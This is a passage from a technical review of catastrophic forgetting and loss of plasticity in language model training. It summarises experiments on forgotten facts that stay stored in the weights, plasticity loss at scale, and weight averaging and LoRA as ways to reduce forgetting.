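In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact followed by ten others. The model answered questions about the first fact correctly 44% to 48% of the time if the later facts came with varied examples, and 8% to 9% of the time if they came as repeated statements. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. They note, however, that repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the size of the changes may explain part of the result.

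Some of the forgotten facts were still in the weights. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but the statement itself typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when first taught. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained a fact taught later.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found similar evidence about facts learned in pre-training. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people and tracked facts it had known beforehand. Its recall of these facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly. Since the model never saw the old facts again, they must still have been stored when recall collapsed.

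Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift shared by all the new facts, which pushes every answer towards the kinds of answers in the new data. When they removed the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited one with the same accuracy on the new facts.

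When real products and their manufacturers replaced the invented people, the old facts never recovered on their own, but the same edit restored most of them. A developer who tested this model after ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that it had lost the facts. The slow decline could more plausibly be real erasure, but Palit and colleagues trace it to small shifts in individual facts, which can happen even in a model with plenty of space.

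### No room left, or tightly packed

Kumar and colleagues suggest a different way stored information could make a model fragile. As a model trains on more data, it packs more information into the same weights, so changing those weights does more harm. In a section they label speculative, they add that features learned late may depend on features learned early, so damage to the early ones would also harm the late ones.

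This is easy to confuse with the claim that a full model has no room left, but the two lead to different predictions.

| Question | No room left | Tightly packed |
|---|---|---|
| When does fragility appear? | Close to full capacity | Gradually, as information builds up |
| Does random noise do more harm to a fuller model? | No prediction | Yes |
| Does the fine-tuning rate matter if models learn the new data equally well? | No | Yes |
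| Can careful training prevent the loss? | No | Largely |

The learning-rate experiments by Rofin and colleagues count against the claim that lack of room alone explains forgetting. Two copies of a model that reach the same loss on the fine-tuning answers have gained roughly the same number of bits about those answers. If capacity were the only cause, they would forget equally, but the copies fine-tuned at higher learning rates forgot more.

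A capacity limit could still set a minimum amount of forgetting that no learning rate can avoid, as it seems to for the 6-million-parameter model learning Spanish. For a 1-billion-parameter model and an ordinary alignment dataset, that minimum is probably a few per cent of stored information or less, so capacity alone would not explain a larger alignment tax.

Tight packing fits more of the evidence, including the growing damage from noise and rounding, which add no information. But the amount of stored information cannot be the only cause. The models that Marek and colleagues pre-trained at higher learning rates forgot less than others with the same base loss, even though both groups had presumably learned about as much. SmolLM3 also became more fragile only when its learning rate began to fall. It may have stored much of its fine detail only as the rate fell, but nobody has measured that.

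Packing may be one reason for high curvature, as it is in the linear network that Springer and colleagues analysed. Researchers could test this in language models by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens, with the same learning-rate schedule, and varying only the number of different facts in the text. If the models that had stored more facts degraded more under the same noise, packing would be a cause of fragility in its own right.

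## Loss of plasticity as an explanation

Sharp curvature and full storage would both explain why a model loses old abilities when it learns something new. Long pre-training might also make a model worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An overtrained model would then improve less from the same post-training, or would need more post-training, which would damage more of its old knowledge.

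### Slow learning and forgetting

A developer who fine-tunes a model can plot separate loss curves for old and new text. In a hypothetical example, two models start with the same losses.

| Fine-tuning steps | Model A, old text | Model A, new text | Model B, old text | Model B, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
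| 3,000 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Model A learns the new text well but forgets much of the old, while model B learns slowly and forgets almost nothing. The average height of the new-text curve is 3.10 for model A and 3.72 for model B, and a lower average indicates faster learning. If an earlier checkpoint of model B learned as fast as model A, then model B has lost plasticity.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a formal definition. They take the weights θ_t at step t of training, train a copy on a new task for a fixed number of steps and record the final loss. They repeat this for many random tasks:

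P(θ_t) = b − average final loss

Here b is the loss of a simple baseline, and it cancels out when we compare two checkpoints. The loss of plasticity is how far P has fallen since the start of training.

When measuring loss of plasticity in a language model, it makes more sense to compare later checkpoints with earlier ones than with an untrained network. Even a badly overtrained model can reuse what it has learned about language, so it will nearly always learn new text faster than a network with random weights.

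### Origins in continual and reinforcement learning

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, but much of the recent work comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent's own behaviour produces its training data. The data change as the agent improves, so the network has to keep overwriting its earlier predictions. According to *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow, can lose the ability to learn under these conditions.

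Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained an image network on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the network. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear model, and at some learning rates it did worse.

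In another test, they taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. Earlier training helped until the network had learned about 40 kinds. By the time it had learned all 100, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images.

Loss of plasticity can also occur when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. It was trained with PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to align language models.

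### Suspected mechanisms

Dormant units are one possible cause of plasticity loss. A ReLU, a common type of unit, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input is negative for every training example, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, so it stops learning. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes "zombie" units, whose input is always positive. These pass on their input unchanged, so they can still learn but add no nonlinearity.

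A sudden change in the data can make units dormant. The Adam optimizer divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and the numerator adapts faster than the denominator. If the gradient jumps from 0.01 to 1, then with Adam's usual settings, the updates grow to more than six times their normal size within a dozen steps. In the 2023 experiments by Lyle and colleagues, jumps like this disabled most of the ReLU units in a small network.

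Weights also tend to grow during training. Many networks use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, so the direction of the weights matters more than their length. An update of length 0.1 turns a set of weights of length 1 by nearly 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees. Growing weights can therefore slow learning much as a falling learning rate would. Stronger weight decay limits this growth, which may partly explain why it helped later fine-tuning in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*.

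The units in a layer may also become too similar. Researchers measure this by the rank of the layer's features, roughly the number of independent signals its units produce. If all 512 units in a layer output multiples of the same signal, the rank is 1, and the next layer receives one independent signal instead of 512.

Finally, the loss may curve in ways that make new tasks hard to learn. Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared normal training with random weight changes of the same size. The loss's sharpest curvature on a new task grew in both cases, but faster under normal training. When they trained later checkpoints on new tasks, the loss fell more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher level.

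High curvature in one direction can slow learning in all the others, because it lowers the highest stable learning rate. Along a direction with curvature 1, each step can cover at most 10% of the remaining distance if the highest curvature is 20, and at most 2% if it is 100. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) instead attributes loss of plasticity to a drop in the number of directions in which the loss has curvature at the start of a new task.

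No single measure explains every case of plasticity loss. Across 128 reinforcement-learning agents, the 2023 study found that weight size, the number of inactive units, and the rank of the features or weights were each associated with more plasticity on some tasks and less on others. But a real cause can also show this mixed pattern. Lyle and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that a network whose units are all inactive gets no gradient, so its weights stop growing even though it can no longer learn.

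The 2024 paper therefore treats the mechanisms as separate problems that need separate remedies. Combining layer normalization with weight decay nearly eliminated the loss of plasticity on a range of artificial tasks. Language models normally use both, which is a reason to expect them to be fairly resistant. However, normalization made the problem worse in some of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

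### Resetting parts of a network

Dohare and colleagues also proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds a small extra operation to ordinary training:

1. Score each unit by the average size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Choose the lowest-scoring unit, ignoring any that were reset too recently to have become useful.
3. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it does not disturb what the network has learned.

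In a layer of 512 units, a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000 per step resets one unit about every 200 steps. This rate was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of object.

Resetting a whole language model would erase its pre-training. *FIRE* (2026) reports that a fully reset model did no better in further pre-training than one that had already lost plasticity.

Resetting only some weights may work better. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small language models on plain text before adding passages of repeated tokens. The later Dong added these passages, the longer the models took to learn the skill they teach. Past a certain point the models never learned it, even though their validation loss had kept falling, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the problem. Resetting the attention weights that determine which tokens a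 model attends to restored its ability to learn in six out of six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what information it takes from those tokens never did. The models were small and the skill was narrow.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

In image experiments, larger networks lost plasticity later, but size alone did not prevent the loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models by training models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the embedding table.

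Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with English. One cycle took 40 billion tokens, and training continued for up to 48 cycles, or 1.9 trillion tokens.

After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded the copy. They chose Vietnamese because it is unlike the other eight languages, so the model would have to learn mostly new information. They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text. This area is equivalent to the average height in the example above.

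The researchers reset the optimizer for each new language, so outdated Adam averages could not have caused the decline. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so learning-rate decay could not have caused it either.

At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by more than 1.5% from its level after the first cycle. But every model eventually got worse. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh.

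These changes are small. For the 27-million-parameter model, a 1% change in score is about 0.027 in average loss, or roughly 3% in perplexity. The smallest model's score varied by up to 1.7% depending on which language it was trained on before Vietnamese.

To locate the turning point more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added tests after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. They then smoothed the scores and took the best one as the onset of plasticity loss. A power law fitted the eight onsets:

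T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks a model can train on before it starts to lose plasticity, and P is the number of parameters outside its embedding table. A model with ten times as many of these parameters can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before the loss starts.

They also trained the three smallest models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to ordinary pre-training. These models lost plasticity too, but the 27-million-parameter model did so more slowly. Its score fell back to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Abrupt changes of language may therefore speed up the loss, but they are not necessary for it.

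### The onset in tokens per parameter

Multiplying T by 5 billion tokens and dividing by P gives the onset as a ratio:

D/P = 65,000 / P^0.1731

The onset comes at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters (about 1,800 tokens per parameter) and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion (about 1,300 per parameter). Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that these figures are consistent with the results of Springer and colleagues, who found a decline in OLMo-1B but none in the 7-billion-parameter models.

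The agreement is weak evidence, because any onset above 3.9 trillion tokens would fit the 7-billion-parameter results. The predictions also extrapolate far beyond the model sizes tested, since a 1-billion-parameter model is three times as large as the largest one tested and a 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large.

The predicted onset at these sizes depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line fits the eight onsets almost as well as the power law and puts the onset for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 1,800 tokens per parameter, while a logarithmic curve puts it at about 130. The power law best predicted the onsets of models left out of the fit, but it was still off by about 18 tasks, or 90 billion tokens.

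It is also unclear whether larger models reach the onset at a lower ratio. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data do not rule out an exponent of 1, which would mean the same ratio at every size. The answer depends too on whether the parameter count includes the embedding table, because the table makes up most of the parameters in the smaller models.

| Parameters without embeddings | Tokens at onset | Tokens per parameter without embeddings | Tokens per parameter with embeddings |
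|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30 billion | 6,100 | 550 |
| 12 million | 30 billion | 2,500 | 370 |
| 27 million | 80 billion | 2,900 | 690 |
| 39 million | 90 billion | 2,300 | 650 |
| 53 million | 270 billion | 5,000 | 1,670 |
| 83 million | 270 billion | 3,200 | 1,280 |
| 106 million | 310 billion | 2,900 | 1,270 |
| 314 million | 590 billion | 1,900 | 1,150 |

The number of tokens per parameter tends to fall as models get larger if embeddings are excluded from the parameter count, but tends to rise if they are included. These eight models are therefore not enough to tell whether size protects a model beyond its effect on this ratio.

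The law also predicts only when the decline begins, not how bad it gets. For LFM2.5-350M, the predicted onset is roughly 750 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 28 trillion in its training run. The loss of plasticity by the end of that run could be serious or too small to matter in practice.

### No reliable warning sign inside the network

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for internal changes that tracked the loss of plasticity, measuring the average size of the weights, the share of dormant units, and how widely each attention head spread its attention. They called a head "collapsed" if it focused on very few tokens and "lazy" if it spread its attention almost evenly. None of these measures tracked the loss across all the models.

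| Measure | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Average weight size | It rose in the 53-million model while learning was still improving, and fell in the 106-million model for about 12 cycles after learning had started to decline |
| Dormant units | Their share stopped rising in the 12-million model after the fifth cycle, but learning kept getting worse |
| Collapsed heads | Their share rose in the 53-million model but fell in the 106-million model |
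| Lazy heads | Their share rose before the onset in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model |

Some changes were still large. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units became dormant. The researchers did not report curvature, so these results do not test the explanation Lyle and colleagues favoured in 2023.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng et al., 2026) proposes a more promising measure. A training example produces an error signal g, the difference between the correct token and the model's predicted probabilities. The signal reaches the rest of the network through the output matrix W, as Wᵀg. If W transmits little of the signal that a new task needs, the layers below it learn slowly.

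Ren and colleagues found that this transmission weakened during long training as the model's ability to learn declined. The amount of weakening predicted how much restoring the output matrix would help. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone, although restoring the matrix brought back only some of the lost ability.

### Too much SFT before reinforcement learning

Long SFT can also make a model harder to improve. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions.

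After 32 passes, the model scored slightly higher than after 2, but its next-token predictions had become extremely confident. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2. The 32-pass model then gained less from reinforcement learning than the 2-pass model.

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the 32-pass model in two steps. They first averaged its weights equally with those of the base model. They then found the tokens on which SFT had most changed the model's confidence, identified the units that contributed most to those predictions and reset them to their base-model values. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The other tests cover science and general knowledge.

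| Starting model | All tests before RL | All tests after RL | Mathematics after RL | Other tests after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 passes, averaged | not reported | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| 32 passes, averaged and reset | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The full repair added 2.6 points to the final score, and averaging accounted for 2.1 of them. The repaired model gained 12.1 points from reinforcement learning, but this overstates the benefit of the repair, which had first cut the model's score almost in half. The repaired model's final score was only 0.5 points above the 2-pass model's, so a developer could have got most of the benefit by stopping SFT earlier.

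The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B trained to use software tools in simulated customer service. After reinforcement learning, the average across all tests was 53.8 with moderate SFT, 52.5 with excessive SFT and 53.9 with the repair. Excessive SFT lowered the score on retail tasks by 8 points but raised the score on airline tasks by almost 4.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how common the problem is. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a model given one pass of SFT started reinforcement learning with a lower reward than models given up to five passes, but ended with the highest. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had nearly memorised its SFT data gained as much from reinforcement learning as one trained for half as long. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early SFT checkpoints can be better starting points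 for reinforcement learning, although longer SFT is often useful if no reinforcement learning follows.

The problem may be a lack of exploration more than a general inability to learn. In these experiments, the model generated eight answers to each mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning favoured the better ones. If all eight are nearly identical, the model has little to learn from comparing them. The over-trained model also had larger gradients, yet its weights moved less, which could mean that successive updates partly cancelled out. Fine-tuning both versions on a new set of examples would show whether the over-trained model also learns more slowly without reinforcement learning.

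### More plastic or less plastic

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity" because these models learn new features and forget old ones more readily. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, by contrast, treat the decline in OLMo-1B as a loss of plasticity.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint for a few hundred steps at a fixed learning rate and measured how much the model changed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead trained each checkpoint for about 9,500 steps, on 5 billion tokens, and measured how efficiently it learned. A model can change quickly in a short fine-tuning run and still learn inefficiently over a long one.

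High curvature could cause both effects, because it makes a model's predictions shift a lot in the first few steps but limits the usable learning rate over a long run.

But the effects may have separate causes. SmolLM3's sharpness and forgetting rose when its learning rate fell, whereas the multilingual models became worse at learning while their learning rate was constant. Running both tests on the same checkpoints, before and after learning-rate decay, would help show whether the effects share a cause.

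### Which overtraining results it can explain

Loss of plasticity cannot explain why noise and rounding do more harm to longer-trained models, because neither involves learning. Growing sensitivity explains those results directly. It also better explains why longer-trained models lose more general ability after fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, since Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training hardly changes how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

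Loss of plasticity is a more plausible explanation when a longer-trained model does worse on the new task itself. Springer and colleagues found this on only two of six tasks in the 30-million-parameter models they trained. On one of the two, sorting questions by type, performance on general text did not get worse, which is hard to explain by sensitivity alone. The longest runs reached 4,300 tokens per parameter, somewhat past the onset of about 3,300 predicted by the Vietnamese law for models of that size.

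Loss of plasticity could also explain some of the evidence that small models run out of capacity. The most overtrained models that Marek and colleagues taught Spanish may have missed their target loss because they had become too slow at learning, not because they had run out of capacity.

Loss of plasticity limits what a model gains from post-training, so a model that had lost plasticity might become a less helpful assistant without losing any of its base model's abilities. The alignment tax, which measures the loss of those abilities, would rise only if the developer tried to compensate with more fine-tuning or a higher learning rate.

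## Weight averaging and low-rank updates as ways to reduce forgetting

If forgetting grows with the square of the distance the weights move, a developer can reduce it by moving them less. Two common methods do this without changing pre-training. Weight averaging moves an aligned model's weights part of the way back towards an earlier version, while LoRA limits fine-tuning to a small adapter. Both reduce forgetting in many experiments, but so does a lower fine-tuning learning rate, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the new task equally well.

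### Averaging two sets of weights

The formula for averaging applies to every weight separately:

θ_avg = (1 − a) × θ_base + a × θ_aligned

A weight that is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the aligned one becomes 0.55 at a = 0.5. Setting a to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned one.

Averaging the weights of two models that started from different random weights usually produces a broken model, because the same unit does a different job in each. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model keeps the internal layout of the model it came from. The loss therefore tends to stay low along the straight line between the two models' weights.

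In the earlier example, the pre-training loss has a curvature of 20 along the fine-tuning direction, so moving the weights a distance of 0.2 raises that loss by 0.40. Moving them half as far raises it by only 0.10, which cuts forgetting to a quarter. If the loss on the new task is also a parabola, with its lowest point at the fine-tuned weights, and full fine-tuning lowers it by 1.00, then moving halfway lowers it by 0.75.

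| a | Rise in pre-training loss | Improvement on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The last tenth of the path from the pre-trained weights to the fine-tuned weights accounts for 1% of the improvement on the new task and 19% of the forgetting. Near the fine-tuned weights, the new task's loss is almost flat while the pre-training loss is at its steepest, so moving back slightly reduces forgetting and gives up little of the improvement.

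With only one direction, stopping fine-tuning early would have exactly the same effect as averaging. With several directions, the two methods differ because training moves quickly where the new task's loss is steep and slowly where it is shallow, whereas averaging shortens the move by the same proportion in every direction. For example, if there are two directions, each with a final move of 0.2, and both losses have a curvature of 20 in one and 2 in the other, averaging halfway keeps three-quarters of the improvement and raises the pre-training loss by 0.11. Stopping early at the same improvement raises it by about 0.13. But if the pre-training loss is shallow where the new task's loss is steep, and vice versa, stopping early raises it by less than 0.02, far less than averaging does. Only experiments can show which case is closer to real alignment training.

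### Averaging against other methods at 3 billion parameters

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran such a comparison in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then aligned it on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. In each round of their main alignment method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring answer.

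As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation from French kept falling, while scores on common sense rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues measured these losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, not the base model, so their alignment tax excludes any earlier losses from instruction tuning. They likewise averaged the aligned model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned model.

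They compared averaging with five alternatives:

- stopping early
- penalising distance from the starting weights
- penalising changes in the model's outputs
- LoRA
- a moving average of the weights during training

The experiments varied the strength of each method and plotted reward against test scores. Every method gave up some reward to protect the test scores, but plain averaging kept higher test scores than nearly all the others at the same reward.

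Replaying pre-training text did worse than weight averaging on two of the three kinds of test, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues point out that a sample of that size covers only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, so it leaves out most of what the model knows.

### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two fully aligned. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 raised both the reward and the test scores.

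Lin and colleagues explain this result by the role of early layers, which build the word representations that every task needs. Two models may build these from partly different features. An average can draw on both sets, so the features are less likely to all fail on the same input. Lin and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer classifier, where averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar and the two models rely on different features. The proof is consistent with the result for the early layers, but it may not carry over to transformers, which are much more complex.

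They then gave each block its own ratio and searched for the combination with the highest reward, holding the mean of the three ratios fixed. This beat a single shared ratio with each alignment method they tried, including DPO. Splitting the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because searching over more ratios overfits the reward model.

The method was also tested on two larger released chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as both the judge and the opponent.

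| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

The gains are small, but no score fell. AlpacaEval tests helpfulness, so the win rates do not show whether averaging made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

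Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which in their formula is the weight of the aligned model. The average would then keep only a fifth of the change that alignment made, and 36% of the improvement in the quadratic example above. It is hard to see why such a model would beat the fully aligned one on helpfulness. The results would make more sense if 0.2 were the weight of the earlier model. Developers should try several ratios instead of copying this one, which is easy because changing the ratio needs no further training.

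### Merged models and quantization

Some developers now average weights before they release a model. The released SmolLM3 averages the preference-trained model, weighted 90%, with a checkpoint from its earlier training on reasoning, weighted 10%. This merge recovered its scores on very long inputs. In the quadratic example, moving 10% of the way back to the earlier weights would remove only a fifth of the forgetting, so the example underestimates how much averaging can restore in some cases.

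The merge also made the model easier to compress. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage of its training and found that the released model was damaged less than either of the two models it combines. This is surprising because one of the two comes from the reasoning stage, which had made quantization damage much worse.

They found the same in OLMo 2. Its developers trained several copies of the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models through the last stage, each with the high-quality data in a different order, and averaged the copies into what researchers call a model soup. When quantized to 3 bits, the soups degraded less than any of the individual models they were made from.

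In these released models, the average differs from the models it combines in more than one way, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and averaged its recent checkpoints. At full precision, the average was better than the latest checkpoint but worse than copies whose learning rate had decayed. After quantization to 3 bits, it had a lower loss than all the decayed copies. Averaging the public checkpoints of OLMo-1B also gave a better model than the final checkpoint, both before and after quantization.

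This is likely because averaging cancels out much of the bouncing caused by a high learning rate, as decay does, but without the rise in curvature that decay brings. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues report that averaging during training led to flatter regions of the loss, and they suspect that soups work the same way. Lower curvature should also protect a model in later fine-tuning, but they tested averaging only with quantization.

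Averaging can therefore reduce both forgetting and the damage from rounding in a small model that will run at 3 or 4 bits. It also needs almost no extra compute when the checkpoints already exist.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

Here A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. Most software also scales the update by multiplying BA by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

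A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the low-rank matrices A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, they have 2.1 million, or 12.5%.

Averaging a LoRA model with its base only requires multiplying the adapter's update BA by the averaging weight a, because (1 − a)W + a(W + BA) = W + aBA.

Having few trainable weights does not guarantee little forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* approximates the forgetting caused by a change ΔW in one layer as

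½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input when the model reads pre-training text. What matters is how much the change alters the layer's outputs on old inputs. A rank-1 change can do a lot of harm if it acts on a direction that most old inputs share, and a full-rank change can do little if it acts mainly on directions that old inputs rarely use.

### Code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B

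The common belief that LoRA protects old abilities comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using two kinds of data for each. One was up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages. The other was a set of question-and-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated for up to 16 passes.

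They measured learning by scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a mathematics test. They measured forgetting by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. The table shows percentages, and LoRA has rank 256 in all but one case.

| Training data | New task, full fine-tuning | New task, LoRA | General tests, full fine-tuning | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
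| Code, plain text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, plain text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-task scores are the best each method reached, and the general scores often come from a different point in training, so a row does not always describe one model. Even so, the two subjects differ clearly. On code, full fine-tuning reduced general ability far more than LoRA did, but on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

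LoRA also learned more slowly from large amounts of text. After 20 billion tokens of code, it scored only about as well as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. After four passes over the code instruction data, LoRA's HumanEval score was much higher at higher ranks, at 35.8% for rank 16, 41.7% for rank 64 and 49.8% for rank 256.

Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal learning by plotting new-task scores against general scores throughout training. On code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval with less forgetting. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off. Weight decay and dropout during fine-tuning, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, protected general ability less than LoRA did.

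In the paper's test closest to ordinary post-training, which used a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at lower ranks. After six passes through the data, it had caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* revisited the finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and several learning rates for each rank. At high ranks, the loss fell along the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, learning slowed once the adapter ran out of capacity, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

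Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under two conditions. The adapter must have more capacity than the data requires, which is usual in post-training. It must also cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, which contain most of a model's parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million.

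That second condition may conflict with protecting old knowledge, because the placement that learns least may also forget least. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, training only the attention layers kept a model's facts intact and preserved most of the gain in helpfulness.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In one experiment, the model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and it matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

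LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does. In some cases, large batches also hurt its performance more, and a higher rank does not fix this. Each training pass takes about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, because LoRA does not compute gradients for the frozen weights.

These experiments measured learning but not forgetting, so they do not show whether an adapter that learns as much also preserves as much. They do rule out one simple explanation for LoRA's apparent advantage, that it forgets less only because it learns less.

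### Forgetting at equal accuracy

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model, on six classification tasks, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy, but the LoRA models forgot less of the pre-training text.

LoRA lost its advantage at high learning rates, where LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced this to how LoRA changes the weights. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 parts, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing parts. LoRA often added strong new parts, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the old ones. In the RoBERTa runs, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and models with more of them forgot more.

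Weakening the strongest new part of each matrix after training tests whether the new parts cause the forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting that part's strength to 30% removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original part of similar strength made forgetting worse. Weakening the new parts is a selective form of averaging, since it moves the model back towards its base in only a few directions. Palit and colleagues restored forgotten facts in a similar way, by removing the largest direction from each matrix's update.

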